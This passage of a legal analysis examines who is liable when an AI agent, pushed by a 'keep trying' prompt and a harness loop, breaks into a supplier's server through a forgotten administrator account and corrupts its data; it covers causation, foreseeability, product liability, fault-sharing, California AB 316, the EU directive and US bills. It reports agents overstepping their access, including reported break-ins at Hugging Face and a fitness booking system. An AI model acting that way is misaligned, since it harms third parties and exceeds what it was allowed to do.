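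The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If the owner's instruction to "keep trying" and the harness's automatic messages would each have kept the agent going until it broke in, the owner and the harness company could both truthfully say that the break-in would have happened without them. Section 27 of the Restatement rules out this defense by treating each as a factual cause. Sebok, in *Damages*, calls this the "Anderson Rule", after a 1920 Minnesota case in which a railway's fire may have merged with another fire before burning the plaintiff's property.

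The same section of the Restatement gives an example in which three people lean on a parked car at the edge of a mountain, and the weight of any two would push it over. No one person's weight is necessary or sufficient, but all three people are causes. The developer's persistence training, the owner's wording and the harness's messages could combine in the same way. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English courts can reach a similar result by asking whether each careless party "materially contributed" to the damage.

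Having three defendants isn't enough to trigger these exceptions. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021) reported that Massachusetts's highest court decided in 2021 that the but-for test is right for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. English law has a further exception for asbestos cases. Because science can't show whose fibers caused a cancer, a claimant need only show that a defendant materially increased the risk. The UKJT suggests that the opacity of AI might justify a similar exception. That seems premature for agents whose runs experts can repeat.

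### The risk that made the conduct careless

Because so many things count as causes, section 29 limits a defendant's liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* explains that the Restatement calls this limit "scope of liability" because the name "proximate cause" is misleading. In a standard example, an adult hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on a friend's toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, not because guns are heavy, so the adult is not liable for the injured toe.

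The harness company was careless because its loop created the risk of this kind of break-in. If a server refuses access and the loop overrides the agent's stop request, the agent may look for another way in. The developer is in a similar position because its tests had shown this behavior.

The owner has a better defense. A shopkeeper might expect a persistent agent to slow down the supplier's website with repeated requests, but not to break into it. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour and the oil later caught fire. The Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia, held that the ship's charterer wasn't liable for the fire because only fouling by the oil had been foreseeable. The owner could argue that the break-in, like the fire, was not a foreseeable kind of harm.

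The result depends on how broadly the court describes the risk. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will describe it in general terms, while defendants will stress the particular chain of events. The break-in falls within the general risk that the agent might do something unauthorized to the supplier's computers, but nobody foresaw the specific risk that it might find a forgotten administrator account and corrupt a database.

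The broader description is usually better because it matches the decision the defendants had to make. Without knowing which weakness the agent would find, the owner could have written "use only my account", and the harness company could have ended the run at the refusal. English law also tends to favor the broader description. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion that followed. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't.

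Abungu goes further and argues that developers choose opacity when they favor performance over predictability, so they shouldn't be able to use it as an excuse. This is somewhat overstated, since nobody knows how to build an equally capable model whose behavior is easy to predict. But a developer does choose to release the model it has. The argument is weaker against the harness company, which bought the model, and weaker still against the owner. Abungu also limits it to personal injury, which the supplier hasn't suffered.

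### What published incidents change

Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person would have known at the time. Before July 2026, the shop owner could plausibly say that an ordinary customer had never heard of an agent breaking into a stranger's computer. By August 3, *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (Stan, 2026) had described several such break-ins for a general technology audience. The harness company and the developer should have known earlier, because researchers had published experiments on this kind of behavior in 2025. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discussed it alongside the UKJT statement.

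Published fixes can also help a plaintiff prove negligence. The federal rules of evidence bar plaintiffs from using safety measures adopted after their own injury for this purpose, but the bar doesn't cover measures adopted before it, even if they followed someone else's injury. If the supplier's server had been damaged in November 2026, the supplier could cite the safeguards OpenAI announced in August and ask why the harness company had nothing similar.

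A company that investigates and publishes its failures helps future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. Judging companies by what they *should* have known reduces the incentive to avoid looking, because a developer can't escape liability merely by skipping tests that others would have run. Some incentive remains, since plaintiffs would still have to prove what those tests would have found.

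### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

All three defendants will say that the agent chose to break in. An act that comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm can sometimes relieve the defendant of liability, but not if the risk of such an act is what made the conduct careless. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site, injuring a worker. New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability because a car entering the site was the hazard a proper barrier should have prevented.

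A negligent person can be liable even for harm that someone else causes deliberately. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole her jewelry. The decorator had to pay because the door should have been locked to keep thieves out. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards were allegedly asleep and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable for failing to supervise them.

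The argument for treating an AI's choice as an intervening act is that the choice resembles a human decision more than a mechanical failure. The owner asked for a price list, and the agent chose a way to get it that no human had suggested. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* reports that commentators disagree about whether such behavior could free a developer from liability, and predicts that it will more often reduce the developer's share of liability than eliminate it.

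The argument against treating the agent's act as a break in the chain of causation is that the chain usually breaks because another responsible person has taken over, as when a criminal misuses an ordinary kitchen knife. If it broke at the agent, no such person would have taken over, and the supplier would have no one to sue. The UKJT compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose acts usually don't break the chain even when they are deliberate. The comparison is imperfect, since an agent may have far more knowledge of computers than its user. But companies, unlike parents, design their agents and sell them to shopkeepers, so the differences hardly favor the companies.

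The case against is stronger, and the classification may not matter much. Under section 34 of the Restatement, courts ask whether the harm came from a risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. The test is the same for an independent act and a force of nature, so a court can apply it without deciding which an agent resembles. The UKJT reaches a similar result for England. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". A California statute goes further and bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense.

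The developer can also point to the people who later built on or used its model. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) attributes the knife comparison to the UKJT and adds that developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for uses that others failed to test. But the shop owner was using the product as the harness company intended, and model developers have published prompts that tell agents to persist. The developer's argument would be much stronger if the harness company had deliberately instructed the model to ignore access controls.

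### A loss that negligence law may not cover

Even if the supplier proves causation, it could still fail to recover most of its loss. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property, but it generally imposes no duty to avoid causing a stranger purely financial loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor cut the power cable to a factory, ruining the metal in the furnace. The factory recovered the value of that metal and the profit it would have made on it, but not the profit on further batches it couldn't process while the power was off.

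Courts disagree about whether data is property. If corrupted records count as damaged property, the supplier can recover the $400,000 and probably the resulting lost profits and investigation costs. If the agent had only copied the price list, the supplier might be unable to recover its investigation costs. Ramakrishnan discusses a nearly identical example, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, and concludes that current tort law offers no remedy.

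The airline Delta faced a related obstacle when it sued the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty update. A Georgia judge rejected Delta's argument that the economic loss rule shouldn't apply, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. But the judge let Delta pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. Unlike Delta, which had a contract with CrowdStrike, the supplier had no contract with the harness company or the developer, so it couldn't have negotiated better protection.

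Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. He compares this to a 2023 New York decision that let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising its employee, even though the loss was purely financial. The proposal is sensible because it covers break-ins without making developers liable for every business loss their models cause. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, which lists Ramakrishnan as a participant, is looking for similar principles in existing tort law. The remaining steps assume that the court accepts the whole $1 million.

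### Why the law of agency fits poorly

If a human employee had broken into the server to get the price list, the owner might have had to pay even without being careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. That rule doesn't extend to software just because people call it an "agent".

In law, though, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. Vicarious liability also requires the agent to have committed a legal wrong, and a model can't commit one because it isn't a legal person. Mishcon de Reya notes that the UKJT rejects vicarious liability for an AI's acts on this ground. The harness company is still vicariously liable for its own engineers' carelessness.

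A court could apply the rule by analogy, but the rule has an awkward exception. An employer usually isn't liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic", an independent course of conduct that doesn't serve the employer. *Machines Without Principals* argues that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, became nobody's agent by defying its instructions. The victim of a human employee's frolic can still sue the employee, but if the exception applied to software, the victim would have nobody to sue under this rule when the agent had strayed furthest from its task.

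The exception probably wouldn't protect the shop owner, because the agent broke in to get the list the owner wanted. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests using the log of the run to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorized. Here that would be when the agent turned to the administrator account after the refusal. This helps reconstruct events, but the log isn't enough to determine which company should have prevented the departure.

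It is also unclear whose agent the software would be, since it works for the owner on the harness company's instructions with abilities from the developer. The rule can also direct attention to the wrong conduct. Suppose the harness's instructions had falsely stated that the model had permission to use every account on the server. The model might then have behaved reasonably, which would defeat a vicarious claim based on its negligence even though the harness company had been very careless. Ramakrishnan concludes from similar examples that courts should judge the companies' conduct, not the model's. He concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage, because treating a break-in as the model's "intentional" wrong could get around the limit on financial losses.

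### The agent as a product

Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so it can reach the harness company and perhaps the developer, but not the shop owner. It also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face against OpenAI, because OpenAI was running its agents internally and hadn't sold them to anyone.

The supplier would first have to show that the agent is a product. The Restatement's definition centers on tangible goods but can extend to other things that reach users in a similar way. Judges have disagreed about software, and Ramakrishnan considers the question open:

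| Case | Software | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Social Media Cases* (California state court, 2023) | Social media platforms | Not products, though negligence claims could proceed |
| *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (federal court in California, 2023) | Particular platform features | Some are products |
| *Ameer v. Lyft* (Missouri appeals court, 2025) | A ride-hailing app | A product |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (federal court in Florida, 2025) | An AI chatbot | A product |

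The trend favors the supplier, but Tech Policy Press notes that most such rulings have only let claims go forward, without finding anyone liable. *Garcia* settled. These cases also mostly concern deaths and personal injuries, whereas product liability law, like negligence law, generally excludes purely financial loss. An English court would probably be less receptive to such claims. Freshfields reports that strict product liability there is likely to cover AI mainly when it is part of a physical product.

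If the agent is a product, the supplier's best argument is that the agent's design was defective. Under the Restatement, the supplier must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Suppose one run in 200,000 ends in a break-in that costs $1 million, an average of $5 per run. A rule that ends the run when a server refuses access might prevent half of these break-ins, saving $2.50 per run. If the rule needlessly interrupts 1% of runs, and each interruption costs $20, the average is 20 cents per run. On these invented figures, the harness company would struggle to justify leaving the rule out.

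Some states instead test whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works poorly for the supplier because it never bought the agent. Ramakrishnan cites a court that rejected a bombing victim's claim against a fertilizer maker because the fertilizer was as safe as a farmer would expect.

The supplier could also argue that the harness company failed to warn the shop owner that the agent might break into other people's systems. The supplier would have to show that the owner would have acted differently if warned, though some courts presume that people heed warnings. The company couldn't rely on a warning to excuse a design it could easily have made safer, and a warning to the owner does little to protect a supplier that never sees it.

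The developer's model is a component in someone else's product. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. General technical advice doesn't count as substantial participation, so publishing a prompting guide probably wouldn't make the developer liable, but choosing the loop's settings with the harness company might.

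The model itself may have been defective. The developer will argue that it is a general-purpose part, like an electric motor, and that the loop made it dangerous. The supplier could respond by rerunning the model in several well-designed harnesses. If it breaks in at similar rates across them while competing models don't, the fault is more likely to be in the model. If it breaks in only when this company's loop overrules its requests to stop, the developer has a strong defense.

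Proving any of this would be expensive, and the companies hold most of the evidence. In many states, a plaintiff can use an obvious malfunction as evidence that a product was defective. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule for negligence, so that a victim could get the case to a jury by showing that the model had clearly misbehaved. This rule would help the supplier most against the developer, whose training methods the supplier can't inspect.

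### Dividing the $1 million

Suppose the jury finds everyone partly at fault. It assigns 50% to the harness company, which overruled the agent's attempt to stop, and 30% to the developer, which knew about the model's behavior. The owner gets 10% for leaving the agent without limits. The supplier gets the last 10% for keeping a factory password on an administrator account. The supplier didn't wrong the others, but courts can reduce damages when victims fail to look after their own interests. The model gets no share because it can't be a party to the case.

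The supplier can therefore recover at most $900,000. If everyone can pay, the harness company ends up paying $500,000, the developer $300,000 and the owner $100,000. But suppose the harness company is a failing startup that can pay only $100,000, leaving a shortfall of $400,000.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the supplier bears the shortfall. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can demand the full $900,000 from any defendant, which can then seek contributions from the others. If the developer and the owner split the shortfall in proportion to their fault, the developer pays another $300,000 and the owner another $100,000. Under a third approach, the supplier also bears part of the shortfall, based on its 10% share of the fault.

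| Rule | Owner pays | Harness company pays | Developer pays | Supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $200,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Joint and several, with the supplier sharing the shortfall | $180,000 | $100,000 | $540,000 | $820,000 |

English courts normally use joint and several liability when several wrongdoers cause the same damage. American states differ, and many have limited it by statute. The choice of rule can matter more than how fault is divided. Under several liability, the supplier would recover another $100,000 if ten percentage points of fault moved from the harness company to the developer. Switching to joint and several liability would instead bring it another $400,000.

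The developer can decide which companies may build on its model and require them to carry insurance, while the supplier had no say in which harness company the shop owner used. This helps justify joint and several liability, even though it can seem unfair that the developer pays twice its share because another company ran out of money.

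## Laws that settle part of the question in advance

The shop owner, the harness company and the model developer would dispute the supplier's $1 million under general rules that judges developed for other kinds of accident. Legislators have begun to settle parts of such disputes in advance. California has barred all three defendants from using one defense. The European Union has made producers of defective software pay for certain losses even if they weren't careless. Neither law would have done much for the businesses that agents harmed in 2026. Several bills in Congress would go further.

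Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a small case from Australia that shows what lawmakers are dealing with. A user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's agent allegedly got one by breaking into the booking system and removing a person who had reserved. The agent had no permitted way to complete the task, and the person who lost the place had no contract with anyone who built or ran the agent.

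### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. As reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The version first introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), lacked the word "modified". With that word added, a company that retrains or reconfigures somebody else's model can't avoid the rule by claiming that it neither developed nor used the AI.

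The final version also addresses the defenses that remain, which the first version did not. Amendments in September 2025 clarified this point, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Defendants keep every other affirmative defense and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

The supplier's opponents still have several arguments. The owner can argue that the agent would have broken in even if the prompt had set limits. The harness company can argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of break-in, and the developer can blame the harness. But none of them can argue that the agent made its own decision and so nobody else is responsible. They probably can't ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the model either. A lawyer might try, by claiming that a model is one of the "entities" whose fault still counts, but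 that would amount to making the banned argument.

The law is less clear when a defendant argues that the agent's choice was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation. That argument relies partly on the AI's autonomy, which the law bans as a defense, and partly on foreseeability. Since the law preserves any *other* defense, the better reading is that the defendant must show that the kind of harm was unforeseeable, not merely that an AI chose it. Unforeseeability was easier to show before the summer of 2026.

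AB 316 creates no new duty. The victim must still prove a claim under existing law, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the bill alongside the state's old rule that people are responsible for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Courts would probably have rejected the autonomy excuse in most cases, so the main benefit is that plaintiffs no longer have to spend money fighting it. That helps in the first lawsuits of a new kind, but few plaintiffs who would have lost will now win. Because the ban concerns civil suits, a prosecutor still has to prove intent.

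Srinivasan (2026) points to a different weakness in AB 316, which assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. Agents from different chains can also affect one another. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an OpenAI model used an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. If two agents damaged a server this way, each operator could still blame the other's agent, though not its own. Srinivasan therefore wants policymakers to require systems that make agents' actions traceable.

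### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's new product liability law is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. The deadline is December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. The courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

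The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes on a disk or through the cloud. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm this behavior causes. This is the closest European equivalent to AB 316, and it is stronger because liability doesn't depend on fault.

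A manufacturer that still controls a product's software after the sale is also liable for defects that an update introduces, and for leaving out an update needed to keep the product safe. If a harness company replaces the model behind its agent, and the new model is more willing to use passwords it finds, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent was safe when the customer bought it. The law also treats a substantially modified product as a new one. According to DataGuidance, the modification can come from a software update or from an AI system's continuous learning, so an agent first sold in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major change in 2027.

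Victims will often struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, so the directive lets them prove something easier. The court then presumes the rest unless the company disproves it.

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence when required to | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
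| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance for technical reasons, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely, or both |

The last row could matter most for agents. An agent told to free up space on a home computer might log in to a neighbor's storage drive and erase the family photographs on it. The neighbor couldn't explain why the model did it, but if other people's copies of the same agent had also wiped drives after access errors, a court could find a defect likely and presume there was one. The company could still respond with logs showing that the computer's owner had typed the command.

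The company might also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states can remove this defense, and it is now weak for agents that use stray credentials, because researchers and the companies themselves have published so much about such agents.

### A bought model in a new harness

Under the directive, a firm that wraps a bought model in its own harness is fairly clearly the manufacturer of the resulting agent. The definition, which DataGuidance quotes, includes anyone who develops a product or puts their own name or trademark on it, and the firm does both. The model is a component, and its developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The victim can then demand full compensation from either company.

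A component maker has a defense if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. If the model tried to stop and the harness overrode it, the harness company alone would probably be liable. If the model searches for passwords whatever harness it runs in, the model's maker and the harness company would both be liable. American component rules would give a similar result, except that under them the victim would have to prove someone was careless.

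A firm that modifies a finished product can also become its manufacturer. If it retrains a model to remove the safety training, without the original developer's agreement, and then sells the result, it takes on the manufacturer's liability for the change. Someone who types a goal isn't a manufacturer, so the shop owner owes nothing under the directive. The owner's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

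The definition also covers a company that develops a product for its own use. So OpenAI couldn't avoid European product liability just because it never sold the agents that attacked Hugging Face, at least if it first used them inside the EU.

### The losses Europe leaves out

Hugging Face would still have no claim because the directive covers only damage to natural persons, as the European Parliament notes in its summary. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, unless the property is used exclusively for work or the data is used professionally. Purely financial losses and invasions of privacy aren't enough by themselves.

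These limits exclude almost everyone harmed in the cases of 2026. The data that agents destroyed at PocketOS and copied from Hugging Face belonged to businesses. The person whose private information a Claude model read in January suffered an invasion of privacy, and the person bumped from the fitness class missed a workout, but neither kind of harm is covered. The neighbor with the photographs could claim compensation, though probably not much if a free backup existed.

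The directive's limits make sense for the accidents product liability law was designed for. A factory that buys a faulty machine can negotiate a warranty and insure its output, unlike a consumer who buys a faulty toaster. But when a stranger's agent enters a company's server, the company has had no chance to negotiate. It has to rely on national negligence law, where it faces the difficulties of proof that the directive removes for consumers.

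### The FTC blames the business that uses the agent

No U.S. federal law does what AB 316 does, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar position. In September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that businesses using AI agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Bolt's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports the same warning, that human operators, not the tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI.

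The FTC can defend this position more easily than a prosecutor can, because a business can treat consumers deceptively or unfairly without meaning to. Zweifel-Keegan therefore concludes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer protection liability extends to what agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not be as broad.

The position also concerns operators more than developers. In 2024 Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He warned that penalizing a developer for how other people might use a general tool would stretch the agency's powers and discourage innovation. The two views are consistent if responsibility lies with whoever deploys the tool. But in that case, a model developer faces little risk from the FTC unless it also runs the agent.

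FTC Chair Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the agency shouldn't be an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. A harness company that advertises guardrails that don't work is therefore a more likely target than one whose agent broke into a server. Victims can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

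### Bills aimed at model developers

The Trump administration has also chosen to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But Stanciuc also cites law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. In December, Rossini (2026, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*) still saw important gaps in the law, especially for model developers.

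The gap is widest there because the developer is furthest from the run. It didn't write the goal or choose the permissions, and if the harm is purely financial, it may have owed the victim no duty. Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Existing law does sometimes allow claims against a supplier. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination case against the software company Workday. A court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it.

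Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close the gap with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law under which Morris was convicted. 葉 (2026) sets out the bill's terms in a Chinese-language news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, from 2025, would turn product liability rules into a federal law for AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026).

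| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators | They knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers | They knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | They caused harm, even if they took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Negligent design, failure to warn, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
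| AI LEAD Act | Deployers | They substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Their model caused a catastrophe, with no need to prove fault |

The Hawley-Murphy bill would remove the need to show that somebody intended the access, a requirement that probably protects OpenAI from prosecution. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack by the time it restarted its tests on July 7, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The programmer in the first example, who knew nothing about the password, would be safe. But the bill attaches criminal penalties to what a developer merely should have known, and Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. That is harsh for a failure of care, and stricter than the bill's test for operators. Civil liability would suit a should-have-known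 standard better. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced the bill, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described it a day later as a plan.

A company that sits between a model's developer and its users is hard to classify under the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says that a deployer can seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. If a court treated the harness company as only a deployer, it might be dismissed from the supplier's lawsuit, even though its loop kept the agent running after the agent tried to stop. The company would remain a defendant if wrapping the model counted as a substantial modification. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI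 LEAD Act* summary lists individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, so a company like the supplier might need an attorney general to sue on its behalf.

Bexis (2025), writing from the defendants' side, objects that the bill's findings seem to rest on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. This is a fair point about the findings, but lawmakers don't have to wait for a verdict before deciding who should pay. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another proposal, a discussion draft that would create negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers but also override state AI rules. Depending on the final wording, it could override AB 316.

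### Whether to charge developers, operators or both

The best argument for holding developers responsible is that only they can make a model safer for all its users at once. They also hold the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few laboratories can see the training and safety choices, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She is less worried about proof. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

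The usual objection to liability is that it slows innovation. Senator Cynthia Lummis made this case for her 2025 bill, which would have given developers some immunity when professionals use their tools, though not for recklessness. Her office said that outdated rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk", according to NBC News. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that several Republicans at a Senate hearing on September 30 worried about falling behind China. The objection has some force when a doctor relies on a wrong answer, because the doctor can check it, but much less when an agent breaks into a stranger's server. The damage costs the same whoever pays for it, so if the AI industry doesn't pay, the stranger is subsidizing the industry.

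Insurance is also a reason to hold the developer liable, up to a point. Suppose again that one run in 200,000 ends in a $1 million break-in. A shop that runs its agent 200 times a year has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a loss that could close it. A developer whose model does 100 million runs a year can expect about 500 break-ins, costing $500 million in total, or a predictable $5 a run that it can add to its prices.

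But a flat price gives customers no reason to be careful. If half of them use a harness that halves the risk, their runs cause $2.50 in expected damage and everyone else's cause $5, yet all of them pay $3.75. The developer would have to inspect harnesses and charge accordingly, as insurers do with buildings. Insurance also works best when losses are independent, and one bad update can raise the risk for every customer on the same day. The Future of Life Institute's bill includes a finding that no victim, deployer or downstream provider could absorb or insure the loss from the largest disasters. That is probably right, but a big enough disaster would bankrupt the developer too.

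The case for holding operators responsible starts from their control over each run of the agent. In TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, Anna Collard, an executive at the security company KnowBe4 Africa, says the deploying organization decides what an agent can access and which safeguards constrain it. If the organization later calls an incident a "misconfiguration", she adds, that may be evidence that it breached its duty. The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever runs a model liable for everything it does, including under criminal law. Under this proposal, Google would be liable for the actions of the Chinese model Kimi if it ran Kimi on its own hardware.

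The EU's directive offers a sensible compromise on open models, which developers publish for anyone to download. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Strict liability for developers might end open releases altogether, because developers can't monitor how an open model is used, withdraw it or stop people from removing its safety training. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen defenses and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts this argument. A rule that held only developers liable would also leave victims without compensation whenever the developer was abroad and out of reach.

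The weakness of holding only operators liable is that many are small and none trained the model. The supplier would win its case, but the shop owner couldn't pay. A developer that had seen its model get around access controls in testing would have no legal reason to fix the problem, only complaints from its customers.

It is therefore better to hold the business that runs the agent and the companies that built it all liable for break-ins, and to let the victim collect from any of them, because each controls something the others can't. The drawback is that several companies would insure against the same loss and then argue in court about their shares. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law courts probably won't impose strict liability on makers of AI they consider socially useful. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who testified at the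 September hearing, wants Congress to impose it on both developers and deployers, but only for serious physical injury or death. For other damage from an agent's cyberattack, he would rely on a new right to sue under the hacking law.

Even a generous right to sue does little about small harms, because nobody will hire a lawyer over a lost place in a fitness class. If agents take thousands of such places, only a regulator or a class action is likely to address the harm.

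## Dividing responsibility by degree, and whether the model can bear any

The jury's percentages in the supplier's lawsuit were invented, and a real jury would have to rely on little more than intuition. Some computer scientists think degrees of responsibility can be calculated. Their methods help explain why the shares should differ, but they depend on choices that a court would still have to make. They also raise the question of whether the model, which chose to break in but got no share, can bear any responsibility.

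### How close each factor was to being decisive

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory. So they ask how many other votes would have to change before one person's vote became decisive. If five voters switch sides, the result is 6–5, and any of the remaining six could then reverse it. When *k* is the smallest number of changes needed, a factor's degree of responsibility is

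1/(*k* + 1).

Each voter in the 11–0 election therefore has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election no other votes need to change, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. A factor that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

Suppose that the break-in at the supplier needed a model willing to use the administrator account and something to keep it going after the refusal. The owner's "keep trying" and the harness's automatic messages would each have been enough, and both were present:

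*break-in* = *willing model* and (*prompt* or *harness messages*)

A model without that disposition would have left the account alone regardless of the prompt and harness messages, so the disposition scores 1. Removing the prompt alone would have changed nothing, because the harness messages would still have pushed the agent on. The prompt makes a difference only after one other change, removing the harness messages, so it scores 1/2. The harness messages score 1/2 for the same reason.

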